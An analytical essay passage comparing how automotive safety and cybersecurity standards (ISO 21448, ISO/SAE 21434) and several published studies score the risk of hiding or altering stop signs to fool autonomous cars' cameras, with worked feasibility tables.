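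Detection is easy to measure in principle. With the road authority's permission, testers could put altered signs where a misreading would be harmless, without telling the operator, and count how many it reported. If the operator reported one out of 20, the detection rate would probably lie between 0.1% and 25%, and a year without reported attacks would be weak evidence that attacks were rare. If it reported ten, the rate would probably be between 27% and 73%. Even at 27%, if attacks were independent, a year without reports would be more than 150 times as likely at a rate of one attack a year as at 20.

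Motive is harder to observe, but a change in the cars might reveal something about it. If Waymo found a safe way for its cars to leave a ring of cones, the people who now use cones to stop them would have to give up, do more damage or learn a more technical method. Their choice would be better evidence of how dangerous altered signs are than another year without recorded attacks on signs.

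## How safety and security assessments treat the two risks

Carmakers have to decide what to protect a car against before anyone knows how many attackers there are, so they use formal risk assessments. A team lists what could go wrong, rates each item on fixed scales, and combines the ratings into a risk level. With fixed scales, the team has to give reasons that outsiders can check. But most of the ratings are expert opinion, so a risk level of 4 out of 5 is not independent evidence of how dangerous attacks are.

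The car industry has separate standards for accidents and attacks, and a stop sign with a bag over it fits neither of them neatly.

### Hazards without a fault

An older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera missing a sign in fog. Its current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), aims at the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be in the specification, if the designers never specified what the car should do at a junction whose sign is missing, or in performance, if the detector can't find a snow-covered sign.

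Engineers who follow the standard identify the hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into a hazard. After changing the design, they test it in known scenarios and search for unknown ones.

The standard excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO lists the same exclusions for a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

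### Threats and the effort they take

Attacks come under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is still the published one. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps to lead the working group, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that a second edition was in development in December 2025. Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the law also requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. Under UN Regulation 155, both are conditions for type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

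Under ISO/SAE 21434, a team works out what damage an attacker could cause and by which routes. It rates the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each route from very low to high, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open but gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Levels and points |
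|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

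A low total means an easy attack. Up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

Attack feasibility is easy to confuse with the frequency that safety engineers use. In the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, they rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and whether somebody could still control it. A weather service can count how often there is fog. Feasibility measures the effort an attack would take, and none of its five factors is about motive. Anyone can put a bag over a stop sign on any day of the year, so the feasibility of that attack is close to the maximum even if nobody ever does it.

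### A bag and a pattern

The table rates four ways of hiding a stop sign, using the standard's example points. The choice of levels is a judgement, and another analyst could defend different ones. The published pattern is one the attacker has tested and found to work on a car of the target model. To get the risk value, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, score impact and feasibility from 1 to 4, calculate 5 × impact × feasibility / 16, and round the result to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of 1. A crash at a junction can kill, so the impact here is severe, which scores 4.

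| Factor | Bag | Published pattern | New pattern, designed on public models | New pattern, designed on the carmaker's secret detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 15 | 26 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

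The bag gets the highest risk value under any reasonable choice of levels, while the pattern can get almost any value, depending on what the attacker has to know and whether somebody else has already done the work. Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs information the company controls. For road signs, this would mean a carmaker could not claim very low attack feasibility just because its detector is secret. It would first have to show that patterns designed on other models fail on its cars.

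The standard's two simpler example methods give a very different answer. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target and rates every physical attack as very low. The other multiplies four numbers from a scoring system for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's route, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges needed, and U for whether a user has to do something. Breier and Hou point out that V is 0.20 for a physical attack and that the product of the other three is at most 0.556. E therefore can't exceed 0.91, which counts as very low because that rating covers anything up to 1.05. They discuss attacks on a car's electronics, but the arithmetic is the same for any attack that an assessor classes as physical. Putting a bag over a sign, a prank that a child could carry out, would fall from high feasibility to very low if an assessor classed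 it as physical.

Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that even the five-factor method leads to inconsistent ratings and that analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

### Whether the bag counts as an attack on the car

SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) describes the scope of ISO/SAE 21434 as the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. A person who covers a stop sign with a bag to make cars crash has not broken into any computer, and the sign is outside this scope. However, the vehicle's camera is within it, so an assessor could argue that anything placed in front of the camera to cause a failure is an attack through an interface.

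The standard defines a threat as the compromise of some property of an asset, such as the integrity of data, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The camera records both the bag and the pattern accurately, so neither corrupts its images. The detector's output is wrong with the pattern, because the sign is in plain view, but with the bag it correctly reports that no sign is visible. If integrity is judged by the detector's output, the pattern is a threat to the car and the bag is only vandalism.

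Researchers tend to use a broader definition of an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as manipulating the vehicle's environment to make the vehicle fail, which would include the bag. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes altering the environment from injecting a signal into the sensor, but counts both as attacks on perception.

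Whether the bag counts can affect what a carmaker spends its money on. When several routes lead to the same damage, the standard's example gives the threat the feasibility of the easiest route. If the bag counts, hiding a stop sign has high feasibility and a risk value of 5. A detector that resisted every known pattern would leave that value at 5, because the bag would still work. Work on patterns can lower the rating only after the carmaker has dealt with the bag, probably with a better map.

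If the bag is left out of the assessment and the attacker has to design a new pattern using public models, the risk value is 4. If the carmaker then hardens its detector until only someone with inside knowledge can design a pattern that defeats it, the value drops to 1, even though anyone with a bag can still cause the same crash.

Breier and Hou call a precise version of this reasoning dominance. One attack dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The bag needs no more than the pattern on any row of the table, so whether it dominates depends on how specifically the team describes the damage, which is another judgement. If the damage is "a car runs the stop sign", the bag dominates, and Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking the sign over seems to follow. If it is "cars run the stop sign for a month while human drivers notice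 nothing", the bag doesn't dominate, because a road crew would remove it.

If the security team excludes the bag, the safety team may not assess it either. Leaves and snow also cover signs, so hidden signs should already be among the triggering conditions. But the safety team will judge them by how often they occur and what usually happens next. Neither assessment then covers the possibility that somebody hides the sign at the most dangerous junction in town at the busiest hour. The safety standard's exclusion of feature abuse probably doesn't cause this gap. An earlier version (ISO, 2019) described feature abuse as intentional alteration to the system's operation, which sounds more like an owner tampering with the car than a stranger covering a sign.

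### The University of California ranking

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) present what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on autonomous vehicles. They reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight types. They define risk as the likelihood that someone will use a type of attack in real life, so their risk score doesn't include how much harm the attack would do.

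They list seven factors that should affect this likelihood: the attacker's knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to conditions such as weather, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. Their first ranking uses only ease of deployment, stealth and cost. They rate each of these 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher values for attacks that are easier to deploy, stealthier or cheaper, and multiply the three values to get the score.

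| Attack | Deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch or sticker on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light, laser or infrared light, sound (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

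The low score for laser attacks makes sense. One worked well in tests, but the equipment cost about $10,000, was hard to carry, and would be visible to everyone on the street. Success rates alone don't measure these obstacles.

Chakraborty and Chen say that the values are subjective and that a study of users should replace them. They don't test how much the ranking depends on these values, but the table makes this easy to check. Camouflage scores medium × medium and the 3D object scores low, since their other values are 1. If "medium" were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would fall to 0.25 and the 3D object would take third place with 0.33. The printed image would stay first and the patch second with any spacing of the three levels, as long as the ratings themselves didn't change.

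Adding effectiveness as a factor could change the ranking more. In the car-park tests, most published sticker patches failed on real cars. If patches scored 1/3 for effectiveness and the other leading attack types scored 1, the overall score for patches would drop from 0.67 to 0.22, moving them from second place to fourth.

The scores also can't be literal likelihoods. A score of 1 would mean that an attacker is certain to use a printed image, and the eight scores add up to about 2.6. Multiplying the factors assumes that each affects the attacker's choice separately, though a protester may not care about stealth at all. People have used traffic cones against robotaxis many times, so cones are a useful check on the ranking. They are cheap and easy to deploy but not at all stealthy, so they would score 0.33, the same as specially made 3D objects. The ranking omits cones and bags over signs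 because it covers only methods from research papers.

The policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), leaves out most of the uncertainty. It puts the top three types under "Highest Risk" without mentioning that the values were subjective. It also introduces a table of eight types but lists only seven, omitting the 3D object, which would rank above camouflage after a small change to the scale.

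### Other scores, other rankings

Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of 35 published attacks on cameras, using the factors of ISO/SAE 21434 except elapsed time. Their ranking is almost the reverse. Two attacks that project images and one that aims a laser at traffic lights get the maximum rating of 5, while the attacks that use stickers and printed pictures get 2 to 4, mostly 2 or 3.

Much of the difference comes from knowledge of the target's software, a factor that Chakraborty and Chen listed but did not score. Kühr and colleagues give 11 points to an attack whose inventors assumed full knowledge and none to one that needs no such knowledge. An attack by an expert with specialized equipment and unlimited opportunity scores 10 points (high feasibility) without inside knowledge and 21 (low feasibility) with it. Many sticker attacks were designed for an attacker with full knowledge, so they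 get the extra 11 points. That penalty is too harsh for some stickers, which also work on software that the attacker has never seen. The projector attack gets no points for being conspicuous, because the score counts the distance from which an attack works and not whether passers-by would notice it.

A third scheme averages scores for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of people affected, and how easily an attacker could discover the weakness. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses it to rate adversarial visual input at 3.8 and physical tampering with a car's control unit at 3.6. Changing one of the five scores by one point moves the average by 0.2, the same as the difference between the two ratings.

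These rankings are still useful because they record each team's reasons. When two teams disagree about projectors, their tables show that one worried about visibility and the other about inside knowledge. But the rankings are a poor basis for judging which attacks are more likely, and they can't show whether attacks matter more than natural errors, because none of them includes natural errors.

### When a natural weakness becomes a method

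When a recall reveals that a certain arrangement of cones confuses robotaxis, an attack using that arrangement becomes much more feasible, even though the arrangement's frequency on the road hasn't changed.

Breier and Hou show how much the feasibility rating of an attack on electronics can rise once the attack is published. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check that a car's computer makes on its own software. Developing the attack takes months and scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Repeating it from the published procedure scores 11, which means high feasibility. A car may stay on the road for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack from the start as if it were already public. They also recommend reopening an assessment whenever an attack on the same kind of component appears.

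A security team that watches for newly published attacks could easily overlook a report about perception errors in cars unless the safety team passes it on.

### Assessing both together

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a way to close such gaps. A safety team and a security team start from the same description of the perception system and examine the same five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalization, heavy computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The safety team derives hazards from each weakness, the security team derives threats, and the two teams then compare their results.

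Comparing safety and security ratings can reveal risks that one team would miss. An implausible output, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, rates fairly low for safety but higher for security, because an attacker could provoke it deliberately. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and they did not check them against incident data.

Newer standards also bring the two subjects closer together. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with machine learning in road vehicles, covers both poor generalization and lack of robustness, and recommends backups and robustness tests. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, includes vulnerability to adversarial inputs and requires a rigorous justification for any claim that a vehicle is safe. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues write that both standards connect a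 model's errors to failures of the whole vehicle. That connection is a better starting point than the cause of the error, because running a stop sign is equally dangerous whether snow or a sticker hid the sign.

The main objection to joint assessment is that a shared score can hide the fact that it combines quantities that aren't comparable. Pavlitska and colleagues keep separate tables for safety and security, but the problem appears even there. They rate the feasibility of an attacker putting an unfamiliar object in front of a car as medium because it is a "rare input". But rarity describes how often the object turns up without an attacker, and someone who owns one can put it on the road every day.

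Suppose a team rates two dangers as "medium": a low sun that hides one sign in 10,000, and a new attack pattern that scores 15 points for the effort it requires. If the fleet doubles, the sun causes twice as many misses, but the pattern's score stays at 15. If somebody publishes the pattern, its score might fall to 5, but the number of misses caused by the sun doesn't change. A single "medium" rating can't reflect either change. Even the attacker's effort alone may be too complicated for one number. Breier and Hou cite a study by Schröder and Breier of attacks on machine learning in automated driving, which concluded that no single value could express it.

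A joint assessment can avoid much of this by sharing the list of scenes and the car's response to each, while recording frequency and effort separately. For a hidden stop sign, both measures support the same remedy, because a good map helps whether the sign is hidden by snow, a bag or an adversarial pattern. Adversarial training is harder to assess because it can make a detector harder to attack but worse in fog. A carmaker would have to decide how many extra misses in fog it would accept to raise an attacker's effort score from 15 to 26, which it couldn't work out from the points.
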